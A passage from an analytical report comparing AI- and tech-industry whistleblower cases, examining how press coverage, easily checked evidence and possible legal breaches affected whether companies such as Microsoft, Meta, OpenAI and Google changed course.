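| Instagram Kids | Company research | Access to data, new laws | Press, SEC, Congress | Not to mislead investors | Product paused; moderate |
| Meta's chatbot rules | The rules themselves | None known | Press, then attorneys general and Congress | Child and consumer protection | Passages removed; very strong |
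| Tumbler Ridge | The user's messages | Tell the police | None until after the deaths | None identified | Referral rule changed; weak |
| Adult mode | None published | Do not launch | None known before her dismissal | Child protection, in some places | Launch shelved; weak |
| Gebru's paper | The paper | Explain the objections, open up the review process | Press, academics, Congress | None identified | Review and exit rules changed; strong, but for the protest over her exit |
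| Oil contracts | Internal documents | Limit work that expands production | Press, shareholders | Not to mislead investors | Energy principles adopted; weak |

Press coverage made the most visible difference. Microsoft blocked the prompts two days after CNBC's story, but had not done so during three months of internal reports. Facebook paused Instagram Kids 13 days after the Journal's article. OpenAI announced its new approach to police referrals within a week of the first news about the account, eight months after its staff had debated whether to refer the account to police.

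Companies gave way where the change was easy, such as blocking a phrase, deleting a rule or pausing an unreleased product. Publicity was not enough for Gebru or the Alpines, because Google would have had to slow its work on language models and Microsoft would have had to give up profitable customers. The engineers in *It's about power* also found that they could easily get bugs fixed but had almost no hope of success when they objected to the whole business. A worker whose finding is hard for the company to act on might do better to look for a smaller part that it could fix quickly, while being honest that the rest remains.

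Nearly everyone had something in writing, so this alone does not explain why some succeeded. Evidence that a stranger could check in a few minutes seems to have been especially effective. For example, a reporter could type "pro choice" into Copilot or read the sentence in Meta's rules. Instagram's research was much more detailed, but Facebook could dispute its samples and interpretation.

Making a clear request mattered less than one might expect. Jones made the most precise requests, but Microsoft apparently met none of them and chose an easier fix of its own. The person who leaked Meta's rules made no known request, because the remedy was obvious. Still, Jones's list lets anyone see how far Microsoft's response fell short, which helps the next person who raises the problem.

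No regulator or court ordered any of the changes in the table. But because Haugen and Jones reported possible breaches of the law, they had an authority to write to, and journalists and politicians had a reason to pay attention. Whether a law might have been broken also affected what protection the workers had. Haugen's disclosures concerned securities law, which has its own whistleblower programme, while Gebru's paper described risks that mostly involved no breach of the law.

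Of the six publicly named people at the centre of these cases, only Jones stayed at his company. Haugen and the two Alpines resigned, Gebru says Google forced her out, and OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister. OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal means it may not have been retaliation. Many of the 30 whistleblowers from other industries also suffered for speaking up, but both groups consist of people whose disputes became news, so their experiences may not be typical.

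That selection affects the whole comparison, which leaves out both failures and successes that got no publicity. AIWI found that all six named cases it has published, including those of Jones, Haugen, Gebru and Daniel Kokotajlo, had some impact on the company. But it counts public scrutiny as an impact, and a case with no scrutiny would probably not be on its list. It also relied on public information and did not ask the companies to confirm it.

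Internal reports may often succeed without the public hearing about them. The engineer who reported the error in crane safety software appears in the research only because someone interviewed him. Companies have little incentive to publish such stories, since each begins with a fault in a product, and the employee may be bound by an NDA. A worker who reads only the famous cases will therefore probably underestimate how often ordinary internal reports work, particularly when the fault is cheap to fix.
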